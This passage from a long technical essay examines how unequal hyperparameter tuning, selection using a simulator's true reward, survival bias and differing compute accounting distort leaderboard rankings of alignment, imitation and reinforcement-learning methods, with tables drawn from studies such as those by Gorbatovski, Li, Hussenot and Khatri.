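The methods score nearly the same with the 3B model, but with the 8B model all four pairwise methods beat all four pointwise ones on AlpacaEval 2, by an average of 5.1 points. There are 70 ways to split eight methods into two groups of four, so this result would arise by chance once in 70 (p = 0.014). Gorbatovski and colleagues found the same split on three other measures for the 8B model, and also with Mistral, a 7B model.

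The order within the pairwise group, however, means little. ORPO leads IPO by 0.07 points at 8B, but the standard error of each score is around 0.8. When Gorbatovski and colleagues averaged each method's three best settings, IPO led with 27.07, and ORPO fell from first to fourth among the pairwise methods with 25.67. ORPO had led because of one good setting, and its next-best settings were clearly worse.

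The clearest evidence that tuning can change an alignment method's results comes from ORPO and ASFT, whose original versions have no adjustable β. Gorbatovski and colleagues added one and tuned it. On summaries, ASFT's win rate rose by 43.4 points to the 87.2% in the table. On AlpacaEval 2 at 8B, ASFT gained 8.27 points and ORPO gained 3.46. Without its gain, ORPO would have scored about 24.8 and ranked last among the pairwise methods instead of first, though still above every pointwise method.

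The methods were not tuned fully equally: at 8B, SimPO got one learning rate, DPO and IPO got three, and the rest got four. By the reasoning of Dodge and colleagues, these differences strengthen the case for pairwise losses, since no pairwise method had a larger budget than any pointwise one. SimPO beat NCA by more than four points after about a fifth as many trials. But SimPO's inventors had already recommended some of its settings, so its seven trials built on an earlier search not included in that count. Three of the four pointwise methods also did best at the lowest learning rate tried, so their best rates may be lower still, in which case a wider search would narrow the gap.

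Another weakness is that Gorbatovski and colleagues appear to have picked the best settings using the same benchmarks on which they report results. Each best score therefore partly reflects luck, although the top-three averages show the same gap between the groups.

They attribute the gap to some prompts receiving higher scores than others whichever response the policy gives. A pointwise loss uses part of the model's capacity to remove these differences, while a pairwise loss is unaffected by them. They tested the idea with very small networks on artificial data. The pairwise losses did better when a network had just enough capacity to remove the differences but not enough to also rank the harder pairs. With more capacity, the gap disappeared. The experiment shows that the mechanism can work, but its setup was very different from a language model.

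### A wider comparison on a smaller model

Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, covered more kinds of method, including PPO and others that use a reward model. They compared 17 algorithms according to their abstract, though the results table has 18 rows. For each algorithm, they chose three hyperparameters after consulting its inventors and tried about three values of each. In total, they did more than 3,500 training runs on a 2B model.

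They then measured how often a larger model, acting as judge, preferred each trained policy to the model it started from. These are some of the results:

| Algorithm | Summaries | Helpful and harmless answers |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| DPO | 69% | 69% |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% |
| Best-of-N cloning | 68% | 58% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |

REINFORCE is much older and simpler than PPO. GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average for several answers to the same prompt, so it doesn't need PPO's extra network for predicting reward. Spangher and colleagues conclude that these two simpler methods performed best, along with DPO, IPO and best-of-N cloning.

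The win rates can't support a detailed ranking. Each comes from 200 prompts, which gives a margin of error of six or seven percentage points, and the judge was right only about 70% of the time. IPO ties for second place on summaries but barely beats the starting model on the other task.

PPO's low score is also hard to interpret. The search covered its learning rate, the penalty for drifting from the starting model and the randomness of its outputs. It did not cover the clipping limit or the settings of the network that predicts reward, which DPO does not have. Tuning three hyperparameters for each method can therefore leave the more complicated one worse tuned. The shared range of learning rates may also have been too narrow, since on summaries with a learned reward model, 12 of the 16 algorithms with listed settings did best at the lowest rate. Spangher and colleagues acknowledge that focusing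 on one algorithm might produce better results than their broad survey.

### Twenty variants with fixed settings

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, built one software framework for 51 training algorithms, so that differences in code could not affect the comparison. One experiment trained a 1.5B model with DPO and 19 variants of it, using five random seeds for each. The test was GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. These are the best and worst results, with plain DPO for comparison:

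| Variant | Accuracy | Standard deviation | Difference from DPO | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.89% | 0.60 | +4.12 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.62% | 1.80 | +3.85 | 0.019 |
| SPPO | 52.60% | 1.45 | +2.84 | 0.052 |
| DPO | 49.76% | 2.27 | | |
| AlphaPO | 41.68% | 5.13 | −8.08 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.23% | 2.12 | −11.54 | < 0.0001 |

With 19 comparisons, one may well have a p-value below the usual 0.05 threshold by chance. Li therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons and lowers it to 0.0026. No variant was significantly better than DPO at that threshold, and only SimPO was significantly worse. Li advises practitioners to use plain DPO.

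A non-significant difference doesn't show that two methods are equal. From Li's figures, the corrected confidence interval for ORPO runs from roughly 2 points worse than DPO to 10 points better, which includes differences that matter in practice. Li states that five seeds give an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference, but with standard deviations of around 2, the difference would have to be more than four points to give that chance, even without the correction.

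Li also didn't tune the variants, but ran each with what the paper describes as its published default settings, because tuning all 20 would have multiplied the number of runs. Li argues that practitioners use the methods this way and that tuning was unlikely to change the conclusion. The gains that Gorbatovski and colleagues got from tuning β make that argument less convincing, especially for SimPO. Li ran SimPO with a β of 0.1 and a γ of 0.5, where γ is the margin by which the preferred response's score has to exceed the rejected one's. To reach that margin, the preferred response's words would have to be, on average, about 150 times as probable as the rejected one's. When Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned methods for maths on a 7B model from the same family, their best β was 0.1 for DPO and 20 for SimPO. Li's use of 0.1 for both methods may therefore have suited DPO but hurt SimPO's results.

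In another experiment, Li compared methods across model sizes, and their ranking changed substantially. The table shows GSM8K accuracy for SFT and four preference methods. Strict marking requires the answer in a set format, while lenient marking accepts a correct number in other forms.

| Method | 1.5B, strict | 7B, strict | 7B, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.36% | 76.42% | 80.29% |
| IPO | 52.24% | 81.35% | 83.09% |
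| KTO | 51.15% | 80.21% | 82.49% |
| DPO | 49.08% | 83.85% | 84.99% |
| SimPO | 38.67% | 85.82% | 80.97% |

Under strict marking, SFT falls from first to last and SimPO rises from last to first. Li calls this a complete inversion, although IPO stays ahead of KTO. Under lenient marking, SFT still drops to last and DPO rises to first, but SimPO comes fourth out of five, so its strict-marking win at 7B owes much to how it formats answers.

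Li also discovered that the component that shuffles the training data ignored the specified seed, so supposedly independent runs of the same method were usually identical. After fixing this defect, Li reran five methods at 1.5B with three seeds each, and four at 3B with one or two. The methods kept their order, but their averages changed, with SimPO at 1.5B dropping from 43.44% to 38.67%. Li did not rerun the 7B models, so their scores are in effect single runs, and the two-point gap between SimPO and DPO could be chance. SFT's nine-point deficit is harder to attribute to chance. The defect also casts some doubt on the 20-variant experiment. According to the appendix, 12 of the variants finished with identical losses on all five seeds, which is hard to reconcile with the spread in accuracy Li reports for every variant.

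Most of these differences are on GSM8K, where the best and worst of five methods at 1.5B were 19.3 points apart. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the gap was only 0.54 points, and the methods ranked in a different order. Li's results are good evidence that a ranking from one model size and one test may not carry over to another. They are weaker evidence about tuning budgets, because every method had a budget of one.

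### Private tests before release

Choosing the best of several finished models has the same effect as choosing the best of several settings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) identified 27 private variants that Meta tested on Arena before it released Llama 4. Arena's operators replied that they invited all developers to submit models, and that a company was not treated unfairly just because a rival chose to submit more.

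The effect of the private tests depends on why the variants' scores differ. If all 27 were equally good and their scores varied only because different people voted, the top variant would on average score about two standard errors above its true level. Fresh votes after release should remove that advantage.

If voters really do prefer some variants to others, the company picks a better model and keeps the gain as more votes arrive. The published score is then accurate for the released model, but a company that tested 27 variants has had a larger tuning budget than a company that tested one. The operators could reasonably answer that users benefit when companies release the variant people prefer. That is true for people choosing a model to use, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to know whether the winner's training method was better.

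### Competition as a remedy

Arguably, leaderboards can correct unequal tuning without any new column. If a new method leads an open leaderboard only because its inventors neglected the baseline, anyone can tune that baseline properly, enter it, and take the lead with little effort. Dodge and colleagues themselves credit shared tests and public leaderboards with helping their field limit the replication problems that psychology and medicine have had.

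Several models had published scores better than the LSTM's in 2016, but by 2017 Melis and colleagues had beaten them with an LSTM. At about the same time, another group independently reached an even lower perplexity with an LSTM.

Tuning baselines carefully takes a lot of computation. Melis and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind and Oxford and used Google's tuning service, warned that the same care would take far more computation in machine translation, where the datasets are larger. Gorbatovski and colleagues used almost two years of processor time to compare eight alignment methods, mostly on models with 3B to 14B parameters. Researchers who do this much work usually want to promote a new method, and they get less credit for showing that an old one was good enough. Competition therefore works best for popular baselines on tests that need little computation. It does much less for a method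 such as AIRL on a simulated robot, where few people have a reason to keep looking for better hyperparameters.

Even perfect competition would push every method's tuning budget up until further search stopped helping, so the leaderboard would rank methods only by their best performance with almost unlimited tuning. In the example with normally distributed scores, B would rank first, but a team that could do only one training run would do better with A.

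## Tuning with a reward the method should not see

A larger tuning budget helps only someone who can tell which trial went best. Developers of a classifier can score each setting on validation data. Reward-learning researchers often compare settings using the simulator's true reward, which someone with a real task would not have.

*Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning* (Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2021) points out that anyone with the reward could train a policy on it directly and would not need imitation. Shah, who led the BASALT competition, has raised the same concern about learning from human feedback in general.

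### How the true reward gets into the score

Suppose a researcher trains 25 GAIL policies on the same demonstrations, using different settings and never the true reward. The researcher then runs each policy in the simulator, adds up the true reward it earns and publishes the best result. A user whose robot has no reward function can also train 25 policies, but has to choose among them using a proxy, such as how closely each one copies the demonstrator.

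Write R(h) for the true reward that setting h earns and Q(h) for its score on the proxy. Then

published score = the highest R(h) among the 25

user's score = R(h_Q), where h_Q is the setting with the highest Q(h)

On the same 25 runs, the user's score cannot exceed the published one, and the two are equal only if the setting chosen using the proxy is also best on true reward.

The size of the gap depends on how strongly the proxy correlates with the true reward. If R and Q follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, the expected true reward of the chosen setting is μ + ρcₙσ. This is the earlier formula for the best of n trials, with the gain from searching multiplied by ρ. Here are the two hypothetical methods from before, with 20 trials each. A has the higher average, but B's scores vary more.

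| Correlation of proxy with true reward | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the true reward itself) | 51.9 | 53.6 |
| 0.5 | 50.9 | 50.8 |
| 0.3 | 50.6 | 49.7 |
| 0 (a random pick) | 50.0 | 48.0 |

B leads only if the correlation is above about 0.53. Both methods had the same number of trials, so requiring equal tuning budgets would not have prevented the reversal.

Hussenot and colleagues described selection on the true reward as common practice in 2021, and it continued after that. *A Comparison of Imitation Learning Algorithms for Bimanual Manipulation* (2024) evaluated each training run ten times, kept the highest average reward, and used a search program to look for the settings that maximised it. It therefore used the reward to choose both the settings and the point in training.

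The true reward can also enter through the data. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) discloses that two of its baselines learned from pairs of behaviours produced by a policy trained on the true reward. The paper's own method had no such help, so in this case the leak favoured those baselines.

### Choosing settings without the reward

Hussenot and colleagues measured how much performance imitation methods lose when the true reward is unavailable. Of their nine simulated tasks, five come from OpenAI Gym, where robots of various shapes learn to walk, run or hop, and four come from Adroit, where a robotic hand aligns a pen, opens a door, hammers a nail or moves an object. They tested behavioural cloning, an adversarial method similar to GAIL, and Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning (PWIL), which rewards a policy for staying close to the demonstrator's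 states and actions without training a discriminator.

For each method and task they trained 500 agents, using 100 settings and five random seeds. They then simulated 100 practitioners, each of whom had 25 of the settings and had to pick one using a proxy. These were the main proxies:

- **Action error:** the average squared difference between the policy's actions and the demonstrator's in the same situations.
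- **State divergence:** the distance between the collection of states the policy visits and the collection in the demonstrations.
- **Imitation return:** the total reward according to the method's own learned reward function.

State divergence worked best for all three methods. Simulated practitioners who used it to choose both the method and its settings got policies that performed about as well as the demonstrator on both groups of tasks. Imitation return did poorly, usually worse than action error. In the adversarial method, the learned reward keeps changing during training, so imitation returns from different runs are not comparable.

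On Adroit, however, all three methods scored far higher with settings chosen by true reward than with those chosen by proxy. Hussenot and colleagues conclude that the usual practice of tuning with the true reward can lead to "significant overestimation" of how well a method performs when no reward function is available.

A proxy may also favour one method over another. Behavioural cloning trains by reducing action error, so practitioners who chose a method by action error got results much like cloning's, even on tasks where another method was better.

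Another way to avoid the reward is to tune on a similar task that has one and reuse the settings. Hussenot and colleagues published the result for every pair of tasks. The table averages those results, on a scale where 0 matches random behaviour and 1 matches the demonstrator. "Own task" means the settings were chosen using the task's own true reward, and "another task" means they were chosen using the reward of one other task in the same group.

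| Method | Gym, own task | Gym, another task | Adroit, own task | Adroit, another task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 0.78 | 0.61 | 1.02 | 0.82 |
| Adversarial | 1.08 | 0.59 | 1.02 | 0.73 |
| PWIL | 1.11 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.50 |

On Gym, the adversarial method leads cloning by 0.30 when tuned with the task's own reward, but loses that lead with settings borrowed from other tasks. Most of its losses come from two robots, Ant and Humanoid. Settings that suited the adversarial method on Hopper scored 0.06 on Humanoid, where its best settings scored 1.10. Part of each drop may be luck. Tuning by state divergence on the task itself worked better than borrowing settings, even when practitioners tuned the borrowed settings on all the other tasks in the group.

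State divergence requires running every candidate policy, which takes time on a real robot and may damage it. Kim, Nah and Lee (2026), in *RACE*, looked for a proxy that needs only recorded demonstrations. Their measure, also called RACE, ignores differences from the demonstrated action that are no larger than the normal variation between successful demonstrations in similar situations. A larger error gives that step a score below 1, and the program multiplies the step scores together as the recording goes on:

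Cₜ = Cₜ₋₁ × pₜ

where pₜ is the score for step t and C₀ is 1. The final score is the average of Cₜ. If a policy makes one mistake worth 0.5 in a recording of 100 steps, it scores 0.75 when the mistake comes at step 51 and 0.95 when it comes at step 91. An early mistake costs more because a robot that has gone off course may never reach the situations in the rest of the recording.

Kim and colleagues tested this on eight simulated manipulation tasks, ranking 12 versions of a policy saved during each training run. With held-out demonstrations, RACE had an average correlation of 0.83 with the true success ranking. The average for ordinary action error was −0.22, with a confidence interval from −0.62 to 0.20. RACE put the best version first 44% of the time, and action error never did. It therefore seems possible to select well without the reward, but a user who relies on action error might do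 no better than picking at random. The experiment compared versions from the same training run, so it doesn't show whether RACE would rank different methods correctly.

### Human demonstrations and equal budgets

Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, trained more than 500,000 agents to find out which design choices help adversarial methods. They judged each choice by the true reward and reported roughly the performance a researcher could expect after trying 13 random settings of the other choices. Their advice is therefore most reliable for people who can also tune with the true reward.

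Orsini and colleagues also checked whether the advice depends on who gives the demonstrations. In most simulator studies, the demonstrator is an agent trained on the true reward, but for the door and hammer tasks the researchers also had recordings of people. Let D be the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a piece of behaviour came from the demonstrator. The best reward for the policy was AIRL's, ln D − ln(1 − D), with artificial demonstrations and GAIL's, −ln(1 − D), with human ones. Smaller discriminators and lower learning rates also worked better with human demonstrations.

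People sometimes pause to think, and some of their recordings lasted longer than the 200 steps the agent had, so the agent could not match them exactly. The people were also not quite pursuing the simulator's reward, since some may have stopped before the door was fully open. Two tasks are too few for a general rule, but they show that settings chosen with artificial demonstrations and a true reward can be wrong for a person teaching a robot.

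*A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank, 2024) gave every algorithm the same tuning budget and varied the number of demonstrations. GAIL, with improvements others had since made to it, performed consistently well. Behavioural cloning, although by far the simplest method, remained a strong baseline when demonstrations were more plentiful.

How researchers prepare the demonstrations affects that comparison. Many studies, including the one by Orsini and colleagues, keep only every twentieth step of each demonstration to make the task harder. Hussenot and colleagues kept every step because they saw little practical reason to discard data. When they used the true reward to choose the settings, cloning matched or beat the demonstrator on almost all tasks. A user with complete recordings may therefore find cloning more competitive than a table based on thinned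 recordings suggests.

### Counting the policies tried online

Many users cannot score thousands of policies with the true reward, but they could try three on a real machine and see which works best. *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work* (Kurenkov and Kolesnikov, 2021) proposes reporting results for this situation.

Kurenkov and Kolesnikov study offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience, including rewards, without acting in the environment during training. Researchers nevertheless tend to test all the resulting policies in the simulator and report the best. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov use the term "online evaluation budget" for the number of policies someone can try, and they apply the expected-maximum formula of Dodge and colleagues to this budget. The table gives some of their results for the simulated Hopper robot, calculated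 from another group's published data. All the algorithms except behavioural cloning are offline reinforcement learning methods.

| Algorithm | 1 policy | 3 policies | 4 policies | 8 policies | 15 policies | Best of all | Settings tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 1794 | 2179 | | | | 2179 | 3 |
| CQL | 1773 | 2072 | 2161 | 2391 | 2603 | 2832 | 30 |
| PLAS | 1475 | 1996 | 2096 | 2316 | 2507 | 2507 | 15 |
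| CRR | 1013 | 1477 | 1545 | 1636 | | 1668 | 12 |
| BREMEN | 883 | 1318 | 1439 | 1691 | | 1795 | 12 |

A conventional table would show only each method's best score, where CQL beats cloning by 653 points. With one trial the two are practically level, and with three, cloning leads by 107. CQL's lead over PLAS also shrinks, from 325 points to 96, when both get 15 trials. The one-policy column gives the expected score of a setting chosen at random, so a user who cannot compare CQL policies should expect about 63% of CQL's published best.

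Kurenkov and Kolesnikov found a similar pattern when they gave algorithms equal search budgets in finance, energy management and an industrial control task. Cloning was often better for someone who could try only a few policies. They acknowledge that an expected maximum does not account for the harm a bad policy might do during its trial, which matters in driving or medicine. Imitation researchers can use the same kind of curve, and *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) reports expected performance after a fixed number of random settings.

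### A thousand points for standing still

The true reward is sometimes a poor measure of whether a method has learned what people want. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues showed this in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) with GAIL on Hopper, a one-legged robot that should hop forwards. They fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5, which makes GAIL's reward −ln(1 − 0.5), or about 0.69 per step, whatever the robot does.

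An episode ends when Hopper falls, so the agent can collect more of this constant reward only by staying upright. Hopper's true reward also includes a point for each step survived, and an episode can last 1,000 steps. The agent scored around 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's level, without any demonstrations. It beat behavioural cloning, though cloning had only four thinned demonstrations to learn from.

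The same bias hurts performance on tasks where speed matters. Because GAIL's reward is never negative, an agent can collect more reward by delaying the goal. Kostrikov and colleagues describe a task in which the demonstrator reaches the goal in two steps, while an imitator returns to the start once before finishing. With a fully trained discriminator and a discount of 0.99 per step, the detour earns about 2.4 and the direct route about 1.8. On a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block quickly, an agent with this reward failed completely despite 600 human demonstrations.

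A leaderboard made up mostly of survival tasks would therefore favour methods with a survival bias. Five of the ten combinations of task and demonstrations that Orsini and colleagues used have episodes of varying length, and longer episodes are usually better. GAIL's reward did much better than the alternatives on those five, but its advantage disappeared when the researchers added a correction that also learns a reward for the end of an episode.

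Test designers can remove or expose the bias. In the benchmark that contains the AIRL results, Gleave and colleagues stopped episodes from ending early on Hopper, Ant and Walker. A constant reward would then give every policy the same total, so AIRL's score of 2675 on Hopper cannot come from a preference for survival alone. *DERAIL* (2020) exposes the bias by pairing two tiny tasks, one that rewards staying alive and one that rewards finishing early, so a method with a fixed bias does well on one and badly on the other.

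Fixing the episode length may not be enough when agents learn from recorded data. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports experiments that replaced the true rewards in standard datasets with zeros, random numbers or the true rewards negated. On Hopper, an offline algorithm still produced good policies. Such algorithms avoid actions that are rare in their data, so if the recordings mostly show a robot staying upright, avoiding rare actions is enough to keep it upright. A high score on such a dataset is therefore weak evidence that a reward model has learned anything.

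### Whether rankings survive

Researchers can defend tuning on simulated rewards because it makes large experiments affordable. They can also argue that inflated scores do no harm if every method gains equally, since a leaderboard only has to rank the methods correctly.

Grading policies with the true reward does save human labor. Hussenot and colleagues trained 13,500 agents and evaluated each one 20 times over 50 episodes, about 13.5 million episodes in all. If a person took a minute to judge each episode, the work would take 225,000 hours. But researchers can save this labor without using the true reward to choose the settings. They can choose by state divergence, then use the simulator to score the chosen policy, with little extra work.

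The evidence on whether borrowed settings change the ranking of methods is mixed. In the Gym results, PWIL stayed first, but the adversarial method lost its large lead over cloning. On Adroit, PWIL stayed last, and cloning moved ahead of a method it had tied with. The adversarial method, which has far more to tune, lost more performance than cloning in both groups. These changes would probably be smaller for someone who can choose settings by state divergence.

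Most readers care about the top of a table, and even a high rank correlation would not guarantee that a proxy gets the top right. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov give an example with ten policies in which one proxy has a correlation of 0.76 with the true order but ranks the best policy fifth. Another has a correlation of −0.02 but ranks the best two policies first and second.

To settle this question, researchers would need to publish the true reward of every setting of every method, along with its score on each proxy. Anyone could then use the same runs to rank the methods several times, choosing settings by true reward, state divergence, action error or at random. The tasks should include human demonstrations and episodes of fixed length, and people should judge at least the final policies. Orsini and colleagues have released the raw results of their experiments, so publishing data on this scale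 is practical. If the leading methods kept their places under every reasonable proxy, readers could trust the existing order and discount the scores. But if adversarial methods kept losing their lead over cloning, readers would need to know how contributors chose the settings to interpret a ranking.

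## Compute, and leaderboards that display its cost

The 500,000 agents that Orsini and colleagues trained were small networks controlling simulated robots. Nobody could repeat that experiment with language models, because one training run can occupy dozens of processors for days. A leaderboard could include a column for this compute, and some already have a similar one. But a column headed "compute" can refer to very different amounts.

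### Three amounts with one name

Researchers often measure compute in GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for one hour, so eight processors running for 19 hours use 152. The column could give any of these:

- **The final run:** the GPU-hours of the training run that produced the reported score.
- **The whole search:** the final run plus every other run that led to it, including those that crashed or scored badly.
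- **Use:** the compute that the finished model needs each time it answers a question or attempts a task.

*Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* (2026) estimates that training a 7B language model with GRPO takes about 152 GPU-hours on Nvidia's H200 processors. Suppose a team tries 24 settings, repeats the best one with two new seeds, and loses six more runs that crash halfway through. The search then costs

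24 × 152 + 2 × 152 + 6 × 76 = 4,408 GPU-hours

which is 29 times the reported run. Now suppose a rival method needs 304 GPU-hours per run but works well after four attempts, or 1,216 GPU-hours in total. A column for the final run would make the rival look twice as expensive, while a column for the whole search would show that it cost little more than a quarter as much.

The compute used to answer questions depends on how popular the model becomes. If each answer takes one GPU-second, the team's model will use more compute on answers than on its final training run after about 547,000 answers, and more than on the whole search after about 16 million. A model built for a research paper may never answer that many questions, but a widely used chatbot would.

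*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports how much compute it took to search for a training recipe. The study took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, its largest run took 100,000, and the longer runs that tested single design choices took 16,000 each. Anyone who adopts the resulting recipe can skip most of that work. The paper also notes that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, used 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, which was 3.75% of the compute used to train its base model. Even a full count of the search therefore leaves out most of the compute behind a finished system, which is reasonable only when every entry starts from the same base model.

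### What PPO, GRPO and DPO have to run

*Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026), a survey of training systems, compares what each method keeps in memory and what it generates. The last column below is a rough calculation based on the survey's estimate that learning from a token (a word or piece of a word) takes about twice as much arithmetic as reading it.

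| Method | Networks in training | Frozen networks | New responses during training | Work per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | policy, value network | reference model, reward model | yes | 9 |
| GRPO | policy | reference model, reward model | yes, several per prompt | 6 |
| DPO | policy | reference model | no | 4 |

This estimate counts the compute needed to process one token as one unit, and assumes that all the networks are the same size and that the method trains on each response once. PPO uses one unit to generate the token, one each for the reward model and reference model to process it, and three each for the policy and value network to process it and train on it. GRPO saves three units per token because it has no value network, the part of PPO that predicts reward. It can also omit the reward model when a program can check the answers, as in mathematics. Networks being trained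 use more memory than frozen ones because the training algorithm stores extra numbers for each parameter.

DPO's advantage is larger in time than in arithmetic, because a model can read a whole response at once but has to write it one token at a time. In *SetGRPO* (2026), one step of ordinary GRPO took 82 seconds, including 48 for writing responses and 18 for grading them. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) trained agents that type commands into a computer over dozens of turns, and writing took about 80% of GRPO's GPU-hours.

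DPO saves less compute if nobody has collected preference data yet. *Delving into RL for Image Generation with CoT* (2025) counts the time needed to generate DPO's training images and score them with a reward model. With that time included, DPO took 2.99 hours on eight processors and GRPO took 2.92. The experiment was designed to make the totals similar, so it doesn't show that the methods always take the same time. But a leaderboard column that covered only DPO's training stage would have left out the time spent generating and scoring images.

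The method that uses the least compute may score lower. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang et al., 2024) compared 13B models trained with each method on the same five preference datasets. PPO's average score was 0.7 points higher than DPO's. It scored 2.9 points higher in coding and 2.5 points lower in truthfulness. A table of averages would put PPO first without showing how much more compute it used.

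The amount of compute GRPO uses varies widely between runs. The run in *SetGRPO* took 22.8 GPU-hours. In *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO took 61 hours on 64 GPUs for a 0.8B model and 90 hours for a 9B model, or 3,904 and 5,760 GPU-hours. The 0.8B run used about 25 times as much compute as the 7B run in the earlier calculation. The total depends on the number of training steps, the length of the responses and the number of responses per prompt. Doubling the number of responses per prompt nearly doubled the time. A compute column has to describe a particular run, because the algorithm alone is a poor guide to how much compute a run will use.

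### Why one score at one budget can mislead

Li found that methods can change places when the model gets larger. They can also change places when the same model gets more compute. Wei and colleagues compared PPO with GRPO at different batch sizes, meaning the number of attempts the policy learns from before each update. They describe the quality of an update with a formula:

expected alignment ≈ c / √(1 + ν/B)

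Alignment here is a geometric measure of how closely the update points in the direction that would raise the reward fastest, with 1 as a perfect match. B is the batch size, ν measures the noise, and c is the alignment the method approaches as the batch grows and the noise averages out. PPO's value network usually reduces the noise, but its errors can lower c.

Suppose PPO has a c of 0.8 and a ν of 200, while GRPO has a c of 1 and a ν of 2,000. With 100 attempts per update, PPO's alignment is 0.46 and GRPO's is 0.22. At 3,000 attempts, both reach 0.77. At 30,000, GRPO's is 0.97 and PPO's is 0.80.

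The training runs followed a similar pattern. On the computer-command tasks, PPO led by up to 5.9 points at batch sizes of 128 and 512, but the methods were within 0.6 points of each other at 2,048. PPO with a batch size of 128 matched GRPO with 512 while using 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. At 2,048, GRPO matched PPO with 18–29% less compute. This evidence favors PPO for a team with 100 GPU-hours, but a team that can afford the largest batch could save money with GRPO. Wei and colleagues trained each of these agents only once, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

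Khatri and colleagues propose reporting a curve instead of a score. They trained language models on maths problems with a program checking the answers, measured the share of correct answers as training went on, and fitted this formula:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R(C) is the pass rate after C GPU-hours, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the pass rate the curve approaches as compute grows without limit. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises. A method can therefore be efficient, with a low C_mid, and still have a low A.

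Their recipe, ScaleRL, shows the difference. With answers of up to about 14,000 tokens, the fitted values were A = 0.610, B = 1.92 and C_mid = 2,542. With answers of up to about 32,000 tokens, they were A = 0.645, B = 1.89 and C_mid = 11,272. The table uses these values and assumes, for illustration, that both versions start from a pass rate of 0.30.

| GPU-hours | Shorter answers | Longer answers |
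|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| 16,000 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| 50,000 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| 100,000 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

The version with longer answers overtakes the one with shorter answers at about 35,000 GPU-hours, or sooner if both start from a higher pass rate. Small batches also looked better early in training, but larger ones overtook them later. A leaderboard that compared these runs at 16,000 GPU-hours would rank shorter answers and small batches higher, even though they reach lower final levels.

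Khatri and colleagues also compared ScaleRL with versions of four published recipes, and ScaleRL reached the highest final level. The GRPO recipe became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, which a comparison at 5,000 would have missed. Some of the differences came from details that would hardly appear on a leaderboard. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the final level from 0.52 to 0.61 in one experiment, but removing it from the complete ScaleRL recipe made little difference on the same size of model.

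Three repeated runs suggested an error margin of 0.02 for a curve's final level, so smaller gaps mean little. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that the plateau usually appears only at budgets far beyond most training runs. Before that point, a straight line against the logarithm of compute fits well too, so a team with little compute can't tell where its curve will level off. Extrapolation in that study was reliable up to twice the compute in maths, but less so in coding and planning.

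A further problem is that this formula may not fit alignment methods that use a learned reward model. It only rises towards A, but in the experiments with a gold reward model, quality rose and then fell. For these methods, researchers would need to plot human judgements or another independent measure against compute, and should not assume that the curve levels off.

### DAWNBench and the race to train faster

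Most leaderboards that have included a time or cost column rank other kinds of system, so they are evidence about alignment methods only by analogy. DAWNBench, a competition that Stanford researchers ran in 2018, measured time-to-accuracy, which is how long a system takes to train a model to a set accuracy. For ImageNet, the target was to have the right label among the model's top five guesses for 93% of the images. It also recorded the cost of training on rented machines, and the delay and cost of using the trained model.

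*Analysis of DAWNBench, a Time-to-Accuracy Machine Learning Performance Benchmark* (Coleman, Kang and colleagues, 2018) reports that training times fell quickly, from less than 30 minutes for the April 2018 entries to less than three minutes for later ones. MLPerf, a larger benchmark that started the same year, adopted the same time-to-accuracy measure.

A faster time doesn't necessarily mean less compute. Entries to the two benchmarks used between 2 and 640 processors. A run that takes three minutes on 640 processors uses 32 processor-hours, while one that takes 30 minutes on eight processors uses only four. Coleman and colleagues found that systems with many processors could spend more than half their time passing data between them.

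The researchers also reran the top entries to see whether the published times were due to luck. Times varied by about 12% at most, so a twofold lead was too large to be due to luck. But of two entries from fast.ai, a research group, one reached the target accuracy in only 80% of the reruns and the other in only 60%. To check whether entrants had overfitted to the test, the researchers collected 2,864 new photographs. The fast models did about as well on these as a standard model.

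The time column partly explains the faster times. Entrants competed on it and used techniques meant to save time, such as starting with small versions of the images. But two entrants, Google and Intel, make their own AI chips and had a commercial reason to demonstrate speed anyway. DAWNBench also offered the same measures for a question-answering task, which attracted few entries, so a time column alone was evidently not enough to create competition.

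### Agents with similar scores and very different bills

In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) retested three published designs for agents that write code by calling a language model many times. They used HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and added some simple baselines. One baseline, which they call warming, queries the model up to five times, making its answers slightly more random each time, and stops when the code passes the example tests supplied with the problem.

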